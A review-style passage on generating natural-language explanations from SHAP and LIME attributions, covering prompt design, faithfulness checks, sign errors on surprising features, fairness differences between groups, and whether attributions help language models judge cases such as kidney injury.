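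To choose a language model, the bank had blinded evaluators score narratives from three open-weight models on 20 alerts, using scales from 1 to 5. GPT-OSS-120B went into production. It scored 4.20 for factual accuracy, against 3.65 for Qwen3-Next-80B and 2.55 for Gemma 3 27B, and was also the fastest, at 5.7 seconds per alert. Its score for completeness was only 2.90. (The commonest faults of all three included exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten.)

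Some of these criteria have little to do with how the classifier reached its score. The evaluators gave credit for plausibility when a red flag matched a known pattern of mule behaviour. To judge completeness, they looked especially for features above the 90th percentile, but a feature can have an extreme value and still have little effect on the score. A narrative could do well on both criteria by describing a suspicious customer, whatever the SHAP values were.

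All 20 alerts were also for confirmed mules. In production about 11% of alerts are false, or roughly 33 of the 302 in a month, and the model is prompted for red flags on those customers too. Analysts said the narratives let them judge quickly whether a prediction was plausible before starting a full investigation. That only helps if the narratives for false alerts sound less plausible than the others, which nobody tested.

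### A prompt for the invented alert

A short prompt is enough for the account that sent 4.2 GB, logged in at 03:00 and had six failed logins. The whole example is invented, including the typical values here.

> An anomaly detector gave a user account a score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more anomalous. The base value is 0.10. Positive contributions raised the score and negative ones lowered it.
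>
> - Data sent out of the network: 4.2 GB (typical: 0.1 GB), contribution +0.35
> - Time of login: 03:00 (typical: 09:00), contribution +0.25
> - Failed logins: 6 (typical: 0), contribution −0.05
>
> Explain the score to a security analyst in under 80 words. Give the direction and size of every contribution. Do not suggest causes or motives, and do not judge whether the account is compromised.

A faithful narrative could read as follows:

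> The account scored 0.65, compared with a base value of 0.10. Most of the difference came from the 4.2 GB it sent out of the network (+0.35, typical 0.1 GB) and its login at 03:00 (+0.25, typical 09:00). The six failed logins (typical zero) lowered the score slightly (−0.05), and the attributions do not show why.

This is accurate but dull, and with three features it is hardly an improvement on the list. Prose is more useful when the features have names like `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum`, though even then the explanation doesn't have to be free text. *NLLog* (2026) describes a log-anomaly detector that gives analysts a ranked list of up to 15 sentences about log events, each with an arrow for its direction and a signed SHAP score. The sentences exist before the attributions are computed, so no language model has to put the numbers into words.

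### How much to put in the prompt

A short list of features is easier to read but explains less of the score. Across 400 customers at OCBC, the 15 most important features accounted for only about 46% of the total size of the attributions, so a list of ten can leave out more than half.

An example in *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how a partial list of SHAP values can mislead. A model forecasts that a household will use 175.44 kWh of electricity next week, from a base value of 152.00. The five SHAP values in the prompt add up to +5.35, but the forecast is 23.44 above the base. The other 18.09 must come from the four unlisted features, which together contribute more than any single listed feature. The narrative describes last week's consumption, at +12, as the strongest factor and doesn't mention the gap. Adding the row "all other features: +18.09" to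 the prompt would have made the gap visible.

Typical values help because a reader can't tell whether 4.2 GB is a lot without something to compare it with. They should come from the same background data as the attributions. In the previous section, a 20 GB transfer had a SHAP value of −0.40, computed against backup servers. If the prompt gave 1 GB as typical, which is the figure for staff accounts, the language model would probably make up a reason why sending 20 times the usual amount made an account look more normal.

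*Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* goes further and retrieves statistics on the whole patient group, along with risk ranges derived from a model that predicts hospital returns, not anomalies. Such ranges are a safer basis for a narrative than general medical knowledge because they describe how the model treats high and low values.

Context can also come from human experts. Padín Torrente, Carneiro and Ortega-Fernández (2026), in *Toward Human-Centered Explainability*, built a pipeline to explain an autoencoder's alerts in an enterprise network. It gives locally run language models the autoencoder's output and the SHAP values, and grounds their explanations in knowledge that experts have validated. The smaller models' explanations improved significantly as they received more of this context, and came closer to those of larger models. An LLM graded the explanations, and all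 the test cases were attacks from a public dataset, so the result concerns text quality on correct alerts.

Some pipelines also give the language model scores for the quality of the attributions. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) include scores for fidelity and stability and ask for five points, the last on possible biases and limitations. They tested this on a power-fault classifier and a model of building energy use. Asking for limitations is sensible, but their fidelity score for SHAP only measures how closely the base value and attributions add up to the model's output. Kernel SHAP, the method they use, forces the two to match, so the score will be nearly perfect even when the background data are badly chosen. A language model could easily present that score as a reason to trust the explanation.

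### Adding feature interactions

If the prompt includes SHAP interaction values, the narrative could show the analyst that the combination of the transfer and the odd hour in the invented alert mattered more than either feature alone. The joint effect of 0.30 appears as two entries of 0.15 each, so a prompt that includes only one of them halves the effect. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 66 for 12 features to 39,060 for 280.

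Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tested whether including feature interactions in the prompt improves the written explanation (*Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, 2025). The model being explained is a regression model with 12 features that predicts the bit error rate of a planned route through an optical network. One prompt listed the SHAP values and asked for a short explanation. The other added interaction values, rules for reading the signs, an instruction to concentrate on two or three features, a fixed structure and a request for practical advice. A compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 explained 40 predictions with each prompt, and two experts rated the explanations without knowing which prompt produced each one.

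| Experts' ratings | Plain prompt, SHAP values only | Structured prompt with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Covers the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Helpful for understanding (0 to 5) | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Two experts and 40 explanations make 80 ratings per prompt, so the difference in correctness amounts to a single rating. The gain in helpfulness is larger, but the interaction values may not have caused it. The second prompt introduced all its changes at once, so the request for advice alone could have raised the ratings. The model was also instructed to consult the interactions only if a feature's effect contradicted what experts would expect.

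Rezaei and colleagues print two contradictory explanations of the same prediction. The route had six spans (stretches of fibre between amplifiers), and the span count had a SHAP value of −0.0033. With the plain prompt, the language model wrote that more spans reduce the error rate. With the structured prompt, it wrote that fewer spans do. The SHAP value alone supports neither claim, because it only shows that having six spans lowered this prediction relative to the background. The second explanation is probably right, since 13 spans raised the predicted error rate in another of their examples. An engineer who acted on the first would add spans and make the signal worse.

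### Reasons that are not in the table

Readers usually want to know why a feature matters, but attributions don't contain that information. If the prompt asks for a reason, the language model has to supply one from general knowledge.

A language model can usefully add knowledge that the attribution table lacks. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a classifier labels a heartbeat as an anomaly, mainly because one part of the electrical signal is unusually wide and another is inverted. The language model's narrative adds that both strongly indicate a premature ventricular contraction, an early extra beat. The classifier's output was only "anomaly", so the diagnosis came from the language model. The diagnosis is medically sound, and a doctor would want to see it.

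The failed logins in the invented alert are a harder case. A language model asked why they lowered the score might give the plausible answer that an attacker with a stolen password would get in at the first attempt. If the detector learned the pattern from service accounts, that answer is wrong and hides from the analyst the important fact that the pattern may not apply to a person.

The structured prompt from Rezaei and colleagues carries a similar risk. When a feature's effect contradicts expert expectations, the prompt requires the language model to look for the cause in the interaction values and revise its conclusion. Interactions are sometimes the cause, but in other cases the predictive model has learned something false, and the prompt makes this error harder to notice by attributing the contradiction to interactions.

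Recommendations go even further beyond the attribution table. In *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs* (2025), a narrative written from LIME and SHAP output explains why a neural network flagged some traffic as an attack and suggests what the network operator might do about it. Readers can check the explanation against the attributions, but the suggestions depend on the language model's knowledge of running networks, so readers need to be able to tell the two apart.

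### Explaining an alert without attributions

Some systems give the language model only the flagged case, without attributions. In *eX-NIDS* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the record of a network connection that an intrusion detector has flagged, and has to explain why it is considered malicious. It doesn't get the detector's score or any attributions, so it can describe what looks suspicious about the traffic but can only guess at the detector's reasons. Houssel and colleagues mention earlier attempts to explain intrusion alerts with language models, including HuntGPT (Ali and Kostakos, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 to make detectors based on decision trees more explainable and interactive.

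Houssel and colleagues compared two prompts on 50 malicious connections. The basic prompt contained only the instruction and the record. The augmented one added definitions of the fields, the names of the protocols, the location and reputation of the internet addresses, and earlier connections from the company's database. Two experts counted an explanation as correct only if every argument in it was a valid reading of the traffic. With the extra information, the share of correct explanations rose from 40% to 80% for GPT-4, but only from 26% to 36% for Llama 3 70B. They explain part of this difference by Llama's failure to use the earlier connections.

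Even a valid reading of the traffic may not match the detector's reasons, and in the published example the reading itself is doubtful. The record gives the connection's duration as 4,294,920 milliseconds. GPT-4 treated this as suspicious with both prompts, and with the augmented one it suggested that somebody was maintaining unauthorised access for over 71 minutes. But the record also gives a duration of 47 milliseconds in each direction, and a 32-bit microsecond counter overflows after 4,294,967 milliseconds, exactly 47 more than the connection's recorded duration. The connection almost certainly lasted 47 milliseconds. The recorded speed of 200,000 bits per second fits that duration, whereas 1,247 bytes over 71 minutes would be about 2 bits per second.

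Attributions would be valuable here because a large SHAP value for duration would show that the detector relies on a recording error, much as the attributions for the newsgroup classifier showed its reliance on "Posting". Without them, the analyst can't tell whether the detector made the mistake or only the language model did.

The same explanation also includes the source address's record of password-guessing attacks. This is good evidence, but a detector that uses only traffic statistics wouldn't have it. Such text is best read as a second opinion on the case, and it misleads readers when the system presents it as the basis for the detector's result.

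### What happens to text quality without attributions

Lukassen and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using 660 narratives about weekly forecasts of one French household's electricity consumption. They combined four forecasting models, three language models and up to eight styles of prompt, and gave the language model SHAP values, LIME values or no attributions. Every prompt asked the language model to help a lay reader understand why the forecasting model had produced its forecast. Without attributions, the language model still received the forecast, the past seven weeks' consumption, the time of year, the number of holidays and the forecasting model's usual error.

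Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored the narratives from 1 to 5. The average scores exclude one of the four forecasting models, a classical statistical model with no SHAP or LIME condition.

| Criterion | SHAP | LIME | No attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.53 | 4.57 | 4.49 |
| Relevance to lay readers | 4.32 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| Relevance to experts | 3.97 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Helpfulness for judging the forecast | 4.30 | 4.31 | 4.38 |
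| Average | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.24 |

Leaving out the attributions lowered the average by 0.04 points. Only the difference in relevance to experts was statistically significant, and it was small. The choice of language model mattered far more, with averages of 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for Llama 3 8B. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, which may have helped it. Elaborate prompts brought little benefit. The best method, which merges seven drafts into one, scored 4.44, compared with 4.35 for a plain instruction, and used about seven times as many tokens.

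The scores may understate the value of attributions because of the rules the judges followed. For accuracy, the judges had to check the narrative against the information in the prompt, and they were not supposed to penalise it for leaving out information that the prompt didn't contain. A narrative written without attributions could therefore get full marks by repeating last week's consumption correctly and adding a sensible remark about autumn weather. None of the criteria tested whether last week's consumption or the season had actually moved the forecast, which is the one thing attributions could have added.

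## Does the written explanation say what the attributions say?

The LLM judges gave the electricity narratives about 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy but did not record which claims were wrong. Faithfulness can be measured more exactly, because each claim either matches or contradicts the attribution table.

### Turning the text back into a table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the comparison, and several later studies use their method. A second language model, the extractor, reads the narrative and lists the features it mentions. For each feature it records the rank in importance that the text implies, the sign (+1 for raising the output, −1 for lowering it) and the value, if the text gives a number. The extractor knows the features' names and descriptions but not their attributions, so it can't copy the right answers. A simple rule then compares its list with the table:

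$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{j\in E}\mathbf{1}\left[x_j=x_j^*\right]$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the rank, sign or value that the extractor found for feature *j*, *x*ⱼ* is the corresponding entry in the table, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. *E* is the set of features for which the extractor found anything. The formula gives rank, sign or value accuracy, depending on which of the three *x* stands for.

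Take the unfaithful sentence about the invented alert: "A large transfer, a login at 03:00 and six failed logins all raised the account's score."

| Feature | Rank (text / table) | Sign (text / table) | Value (text / table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent | 1 / 1 | + / + | none / 4.2 GB |
| Time of login | 2 / 2 | + / + | 03:00 / 03:00 |
| Failed logins | 3 / 3 | + / − | 6 / 6 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 100% |

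Value accuracy is perfect even though the text omits the 4.2 GB, because the formula ignores missing values. He and Martens count a missing value as correct, which is just as lenient, so vague narratives score well on value accuracy. Rank accuracy is stricter because swapping two features counts as two errors, so one swap among four features lowers it to 50%.

The method depends on the extractor's accuracy. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested their extractor, GPT-4o, by shuffling the SHAP values in 60 tables, having narratives written from the shuffled tables, and checking those narratives against the original values. The check flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that the researchers had written themselves. Seven of those contained a mistake or an ambiguous phrase, and one was a false alarm.

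That is a good result on a fairly easy test, since a shuffled table usually produces several errors and the check only has to find one. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, 2026) manually checked a newer extractor's output on 100 ordinary narratives. It was fully correct for 94, and only one of the six mistakes concerned a sign.

### Accuracy per feature and accuracy per narrative

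He and Martens started with 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3, each describing the four most important features behind a classifier's prediction. The narratives gave the correct sign for 95.8% of the features, but one wrong sign can make a whole narrative misleading. If errors are independent, the chance that all four signs are right is 0.958⁴, or about 84%, so about 16% of the narratives would contain at least one sign error. The true share is at most about 17%, because about 17 of the 400 signs were wrong, and it is lower if some narratives contain several errors.

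Counting wrong ranks and values as well, about 30 of the 100 narratives were unfaithful. Most of the errors were in the ranks. (He and Martens generated four batches and deliberately kept the worst, to leave room for improvement, so 30% overstates the usual rate for that model.)

Longer narratives are more likely to contain a sign error, even if the language model is equally accurate on each feature. When He and Martens doubled the number of features to eight, sign accuracy stayed at about 96%, but by the same calculation 28% of the narratives would contain a sign error. With ten features, the number in OCBC's prompt, and 95.8% accuracy, 35% would contain one.

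### When the table contradicts common sense

Sign errors are more common with some prompts than with others. The best-known evidence is a study from late 2024, in which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had four leading models of the time write narratives about football awards, credit risk and students' grades. With ordinary SHAP tables and a prompt that explained in detail what to pay attention to, the models' sign accuracy was between 96% and nearly 100%, compared with 97% for narratives the researchers wrote. A short prompt with the same data lowered one model's sign accuracy from 96% to 77%.

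The researchers then reversed the features' order of importance and flipped every sign before passing the table to the language model. In the altered table, scoring several goals might *lower* a team's chance of the Man of the Match award. Almost none of the signs in a faithful narrative would match the original table. Between 15% and 31% did, depending on the model, because the language models had restored the expected sign. On unaltered tables, they got at most about 4% of signs wrong.

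In the student data, the models most often restored the sign for the number of classes a student had previously failed. That fits the explanation that the models were correcting signs that made no sense, since it is hard to see why failing classes would help. The reasons the models gave in these narratives sounded hardly any stranger than usual. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity fell for two of the models and rose slightly in most runs for the other two, so a plausibility check could easily have missed the problem.

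An inverted table is an extreme test because every entry is wrong and the entries no longer fit the predicted probability, which was also in the prompt. The models may have made some of the corrections to reconcile the table with that probability. The models are also old now.

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide newer evidence from unaltered tables. They trained classifiers on four datasets about credit, employment and education, picked 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each, and had five language models explain the three features with the largest SHAP values. The last column is calculated from the sign accuracy, assuming independent errors.

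| Language model | Sign accuracy | Narratives with a sign error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 16% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 89.7% | 28% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 64% |

In 86% of the errors, the language model presented a feature that had *helped* the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Several entries in the German credit data make this mistake easy. Having no checking account lowers the predicted risk, for example, and so does a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described such entries correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time, which is good but clearly below Claude's average.

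Language models seem to judge which way a feature pushed a prediction partly by the feature's name. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reports this for models that classified financial data themselves and were not given an attribution table. When asked which way a feature had pushed their answer, they tended to go by what its name suggested, even where SHAP showed the opposite effect.

This matters for anomaly detection because a detector learns what is usual in its data, which can differ a lot from what people find suspicious. If a language model "corrects" the sign of the failed-logins attribution in the invented alert, the analyst reads three reasons for suspicion, although only two features raised the anomaly score.

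Average sign accuracy can almost completely hide errors on surprising entries. Suppose one entry in ten is surprising, and a language model gets the sign right for 99% of ordinary entries but only 70% of surprising ones. Its overall sign accuracy is then 96.1%, slightly better than DeepSeek-V3's.

The same mistake can also recur in alert after alert. In the employment data, having one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour in every case. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 narratives, with the explanation that longer experience goes with stability. Someone who read all the narratives would probably take such a consistent claim for a fact about the classifier.

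Telling a language model the outcome can also lead it to misrepresent the attributions. A predicted 10% chance of failing was enough for the classifier to flag a student as at risk. For a third of the flagged students, all three attributions in the prompt pointed towards passing, so none of them explained the decision. The two Mistral models then presented favourable features as risks. One narrative mentioned past challenges to students who had never failed a class. A language model asked for red flags, as at OCBC, is in the same position whenever the listed attributions don't justify the alert.

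### An audit of one loan application

Small language models are attractive for this work because an organisation can run them cheaply on its own machines. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-risk system around phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and took the usual precautions. They averaged SHAP and LIME attributions and put only the four strongest in the prompt, each with a signed number and the words "increases risk" or "decreases risk". They switched off random sampling, so the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

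They then audited the narrative for a 34-year-old applicant who rented, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The classifier estimated a 94% probability of default.

| Feature | Attribution | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Positive | Raised the risk |
| Venture as the loan's purpose | −0.072 | Raised the risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raised the risk |
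| Age | −0.009 | Raised the risk |

Three of the four factors in the narrative have the wrong sign. The narrative omits the most important factor, a loan as large as a year's income. Age wasn't among the four attributions in the prompt, so phi-2 must have taken it from the applicant's profile and made up the direction of its effect.

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks that would have stopped this text:

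- *Membership*: every feature in the narrative was among those supplied.
- *Direction*: the narrative gives each feature the sign it has in the table.
- *Coverage*: the narrative mentions the feature with the largest attribution.

They say all three are automatic and take almost no effort. That is true of membership and coverage, which need only a list of feature names. Direction is harder, because a program has to work out from free prose whether a feature "worked against" somebody. In practice this takes either an extractor, which will make some errors, or a language model that returns the signs separately from the prose.

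*NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system, uses a stricter measure of coverage. It adds up the absolute SHAP values of the features a narrative mentions and divides by the total for all features. Its narratives covered 94%. This measure catches more omissions than checking only for the top feature, but it still gives more weight to large attributions. In the invented alert, a narrative that left out the failed logins would cover 0.60 of 0.65, or 92%, despite omitting the only entry that contradicts what the analyst expects.

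Pratama and Tseng trace the failure partly to the attributions. Income's attribution had its more common sign for only 53% of 100 applicants, which they call close to a coin flip. This argument is weak because high incomes should lower the predicted risk and low ones should raise it, so a classifier that uses income sensibly could easily produce a figure near 50%. The figure also can't explain the error, since phi-2 received only this applicant's attributions. Their other explanation, that phi-2 relied on prior associations about what makes a borrower risky, is more convincing.

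The disagreement between SHAP and LIME is a separate problem from whether the narrative matches the table. Across the test cases, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them quite differently (rank correlation 0.43, not statistically significant). LIME's top feature was only eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Because the table averages the two rankings, a narrative could match it perfectly and still give an order of importance that neither method supports.

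The audit covers one narrative by one small model, and Pratama and Tseng say that it can't establish a failure rate. It does show that a short prompt with the direction spelled out in words doesn't guarantee a faithful narrative. The sign accuracies of 71% and 76% from Van den Bulck and colleagues are much better evidence of how often small models fail.

### Checking and rewriting

He and Martens built five versions of a system in which a program finds the errors in a narrative and a language model is told to fix them. In the simplest, the extractor reads the narrative, the rule compares it with the table, and the writing model gets a list of the features with a wrong rank, sign or value. The model then revises the text, and the cycle repeats.

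With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after a second. Sign accuracy reached 100%, even for surprising entries, which had been a major cause of errors in the original batch. For example, a lack of family support had raised one student's predicted chance of passing, but DeepSeek-V3 had described it as a drawback. Language models seem to usually describe a surprising sign correctly once it is pointed out.

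Some of the improvement may be due to Claude, which was rewriting another model's drafts. When Claude wrote the first drafts itself, their sign accuracy was already 98.3%. A more serious concern is that the extractor both gave the feedback and counted the remaining errors. He and Martens inspected the narratives that failed the check but not the ones that passed, so the count leaves out any errors the extractor overlooked.

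Many of the narratives that failed were arguably fine. If a text calls one effect "slight" and the next "minor", even a careful reader can't tell which is larger, so the extractor's ordering of them is arbitrary. When He and Martens had five models extract the information and vote, one narrative out of 100 was still unfaithful. The feedback kept flagging the value for the applicant's savings as wrong without giving the correct one. Two of the other versions supply the correct entries, which helped most of the weaker models.

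The last two versions added a critic for coherence, which checked for awkward transitions and disjointed passages but had no access to the SHAP table. Its advice undid much of the improvement: rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0% in one version and 87.8% in the other, and 28 and 25 narratives, respectively, were still unfaithful at the end. With Mistral Medium 3.1 as the language model, rank accuracy dropped to about 75%.

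The critic often recommended grouping the favourable factors, which reads better but means the factors are no longer listed in order of importance. I don't think this is always harmful, because the wording can still make clear which factor mattered most.

Other suggestions did more damage, such as reversing a feature's influence to agree with common sense. A reviser that works only on text quality will tend to edit out surprising attributions.

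All of these systems assume the attribution table is correct. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) instead checks explanations against the explained model. Its method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the input and running the model again. It drops or rewrites any claim that the test contradicts. For the invented alert, this kind of test can check the claim that six failed logins raised the score without using an attribution table. The detector gives 0.65 with those logins and 0.70 without them, so the claim is false.

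Kim and colleagues tested language models' explanations of programs that had learned to play an open-world game. A language model used each explanation to predict what the program would do in a slightly different situation, and the researchers ran the program to check. With FAX, 46% of the predictions came true, compared with 14% to 18% for other explanations by language models. When the language model reflected on its draft without running any tests, 18% came true, so the improvement came from the tests. All of these explanations scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for fluency, including those whose predictions came true least often.

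They chose a game because familiar tabular data can make an explanation look better than it is. A language model can often use rough general knowledge about who repays loans to predict a credit classifier's output without any explanation. A narrative based on that knowledge then appears faithful, at least until the classifier departs from it.

### Who receives the unfaithful narratives

Errors that follow particular feature values will affect people with those values more. Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for differences in errors between social groups. None of their classifiers used protected attributes such as sex, age or race. The language models wrote each narrative under three conditions: with the person's protected attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one of them changed to another value.

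GPT-4o mini misreported work experience in the same way for everyone who had one to five years of it, and more of these employees were women and young people. The group included 53% of the women but only 26% of the men. As a result, the model gave the most important feature the right sign for 37% of the women and 70% of the men. There was a similar gap between younger and older employees, and it was essentially unchanged when young employees were presented as older ones.

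Using a better model can fix an error of this kind, but removing the protected attributes from the prompt can't. The study found 19 significant differences in faithfulness, all in the three models with the lowest sign accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had none, although a sample of 100 people per dataset could miss small differences.

A faithful model can treat groups differently in other ways. When race was in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law-school applicants that protected attributes had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced the figure to 10%. The assurance is true, but it took up space in narratives limited to 250 words. Narratives with the assurance mentioned 11% of the less important features, while those without it mentioned 24%, so the applicants who received it learned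 less about their own case.

GPT-4.1 also wrote in a slightly less positive tone about boys than about girls, and describing a girl as a boy lowered the tone. Leaving out the protected attributes removed most of the differences in content and tone. Nobody has tested whether applicants notice these differences or act on them, and the sentiment scores are crude because they come from counting positive and negative words. The differences in sign accuracy are more worrying, because they mean that some groups are given false reasons more often than others.

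### A faithful account of a wrong table

One could defend the language models that restored the inverted signs, because the researchers had corrupted the table and the restored signs described the classifier correctly. If a software team gets the sign convention of an isolation forest backwards, a language model with some common sense might still give a correct explanation.

The language model can't distinguish a corrupted entry from a surprising one. The entry for failed logins is the same −0.05 whether somebody made a mistake or the detector learned the pattern from service accounts. The reader can't tell either, because the narrative doesn't mark which signs come from the table and which from common sense. A faithful narrative at least lets a reviewer notice that something is odd, but it also repeats every error in its table, whether the cause is a reversed sign, badly chosen background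 data or a corrupted input to the explained model.

*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) measured this with anomaly detectors for industrial sensors, which decide whether an unusual reading comes from the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data. A language model then explains the decision from a few lines of evidence, which are measurements and test results rather than attributions. A program accepts the explanation only if it names the cause that the detectors chose, uses only numbers found in the evidence and meets four other rules. Otherwise the operator gets a fixed template.

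Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed the rule-based check, and the other four had only a formatting fault. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted texts and judged 46 faithful, so the rules let some errors through. Two texts quoted a real number but misstated what it measured, giving the 40 seconds the detectors took to decide as the time a sensor had been stuck. Others passed because they contained very little information. The smallest model quoted a measurement in only 14% of its explanations and mostly repeated the definition of the cause.

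The detectors were wrong about 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents gave the operator the wrong cause. Letting the language models override the detectors would have led to more errors. When Klymenko used them to diagnose the incidents from the same evidence, the best one found the right cause for 9 of those 26, but it gave a different cause from the detectors for 89 of the 234 incidents where the detectors were correct.

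## Does a language model judge cases better when it is given attributions?

A language model can also decide the case itself, using attributions from another model as evidence. Klymenko's language models decided cases badly, but they had only measurements and test results. Attributions might help more, because they show which inputs mattered to a model that learned from thousands of past cases, but they might also simply reveal that model's answer.

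### Kidney injury, with and without attributions

The most direct test uses hospital records rather than alerts. Dasula and colleagues trained XGBoost, a tree-based classifier like OCBC's, on 8,000 admissions to predict acute kidney injury. They then had Qwen 2.5 7B judge 300 other patients under four conditions. Every prompt contained the patient's record, with or without four worked examples (two patients with the injury and two without), and with or without the five largest SHAP values behind XGBoost's prediction for that patient.

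| | Accuracy | Injuries found (of 153) | False alarms (of 147) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, record only | 49.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen, with attributions | 52.0% | 11 | 2 |
| Qwen, with examples | 68.3% | 70 | 12 |
| Qwen, with examples and attributions | 75.3% | 96 | 17 |
| XGBoost alone | 82.3% | 103 | 3 |

The paper doesn't print the counts in the last two columns, but they follow from its accuracy and F1 scores. (F1 combines the share of injuries found with the share of "yes" answers that were right.) Given only the record, Qwen answered "no" for all 300 patients. With attributions added, it answered "yes" for 13, and 11 of those answers were correct. Qwen was hardly judging the cases, and answering "yes" for everyone would have scored 51%, so the comparison without examples is only weak evidence about attributions.

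The comparison with examples is more informative. Attributions raised correct answers from 205 to 226 of 300 patients, with 26 more injuries found and 5 more false alarms. Dasula and colleagues give a confidence interval for the whole rise from 49.0% to 75.3%, but not for the gain from adding attributions. That net gain of 21 correct answers would be statistically significant unless Qwen changed its answer for more than about 115 patients, which seems unlikely.

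So the attributions probably did help Qwen. But even with them it was less accurate than XGBoost, which had to run first to produce the attributions. A hospital with both models would do better to use XGBoost's answer.

### Evidence or a copied answer

The base value and the SHAP values add up to the first model's score, so a judge that receives them all can calculate that score without considering the case. Qwen received only five of XGBoost's attributions, which makes the total less certain, but if all five point strongly towards injury, XGBoost probably predicted injury.

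Qwen was right 68% of the time on its own and XGBoost 82%, so Qwen could have improved simply by copying XGBoost. If it had taken XGBoost's answer for a random half of the patients and kept its own for the rest, its expected score would have been 75.3%, the same as its score with the attributions.

The errors don't fit such simple copying, however. Copying half of XGBoost's answers would have reduced the false alarms from 12 to about 7 or 8, but they rose to 17. XGBoost had cleared at least 14 of those 17 patients. The five largest attributions may sometimes point towards injury while XGBoost's other 45 features outweigh them. Qwen would then have followed the attributions to a conclusion that XGBoost didn't reach.

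Dasula and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they call indirect label leakage. They argue that Qwen did not simply copy XGBoost, because it named XGBoost's most important feature first for only 82% of patients and remained seven points less accurate than XGBoost. This is reasonable evidence that Qwen did not always copy, but a model that copied some of the time would produce the same two figures.

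Three controls could distinguish between the explanations. The first is to give the judge only the first model's score. If that helps as much as the attributions do, the attributions add nothing beyond the score. The second is to shuffle the attributions among the features of the same case. In the invented alert, the failed logins might get +0.35 and the transfer −0.05. The total still reveals the score, but the reasons are wrong. The third is to give the judge attributions from a different case, which would show whether extra numbers in the prompt have an effect of their own.

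| Added to the case | Reveals the first model's answer | Gives its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Yes | No |
| Attributions shuffled among the features | Yes | No |
| Attributions from another case | No | No |
| The case's own attributions | Yes | Yes |

The third control is to look separately at cases that the first model gets wrong. Copying that model's answers makes a judge worse on these cases, while a judge that can recognise a bad reason should get better, like the reader who saw that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. XGBoost misjudged 53 of the 300 patients. Given examples but no attributions, Qwen judged 9 of those 53 correctly. The most useful number in the study would be how many it judged correctly with attributions, but Dasula and colleagues do not report it.

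Of the 95 patients Qwen misjudged with examples alone, XGBoost judged 51 correctly, so Qwen could have fixed more than half of its errors by copying XGBoost on those patients. On the 105 patients for whom XGBoost was most confident, XGBoost was right 99% of the time and Qwen 65%. On the 160 with medium confidence, XGBoost was right 73% of the time and Qwen 74%. Qwen's accuracy was lowest, at 54%, on the 35 patients for whom XGBoost was least confident. This contradicts Dasula and colleagues' statement that Qwen fails most when XGBoost is most confident, a pattern they call an inverse difficulty effect.

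One study does include a condition with the score but no attributions. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reports on 120 intensive-care patients. GPT-4o received the patient's data alone, the data and a predicted risk of death, or the data, the predicted risk and SHAP values. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the reports from 0 to 100.

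| Prompt | Data only | With risk | With risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Adding SHAP values to the risk raised the score by 1.0, 4.5 and 0.2 points with the three prompts. This is the right comparison to make, but it measured the quality of the text. GPT-4o wasn't asked to predict who would die. It also had to interpret the patient's risk factors in the first part of each report, and SHAP values provide ready-made material for that. The choice of language model made a bigger difference than the attributions did with any of the three prompts. In a separate comparison on 360 patients, GPT-5 mini scored 96.0 and GPT-4o scored 90.4.

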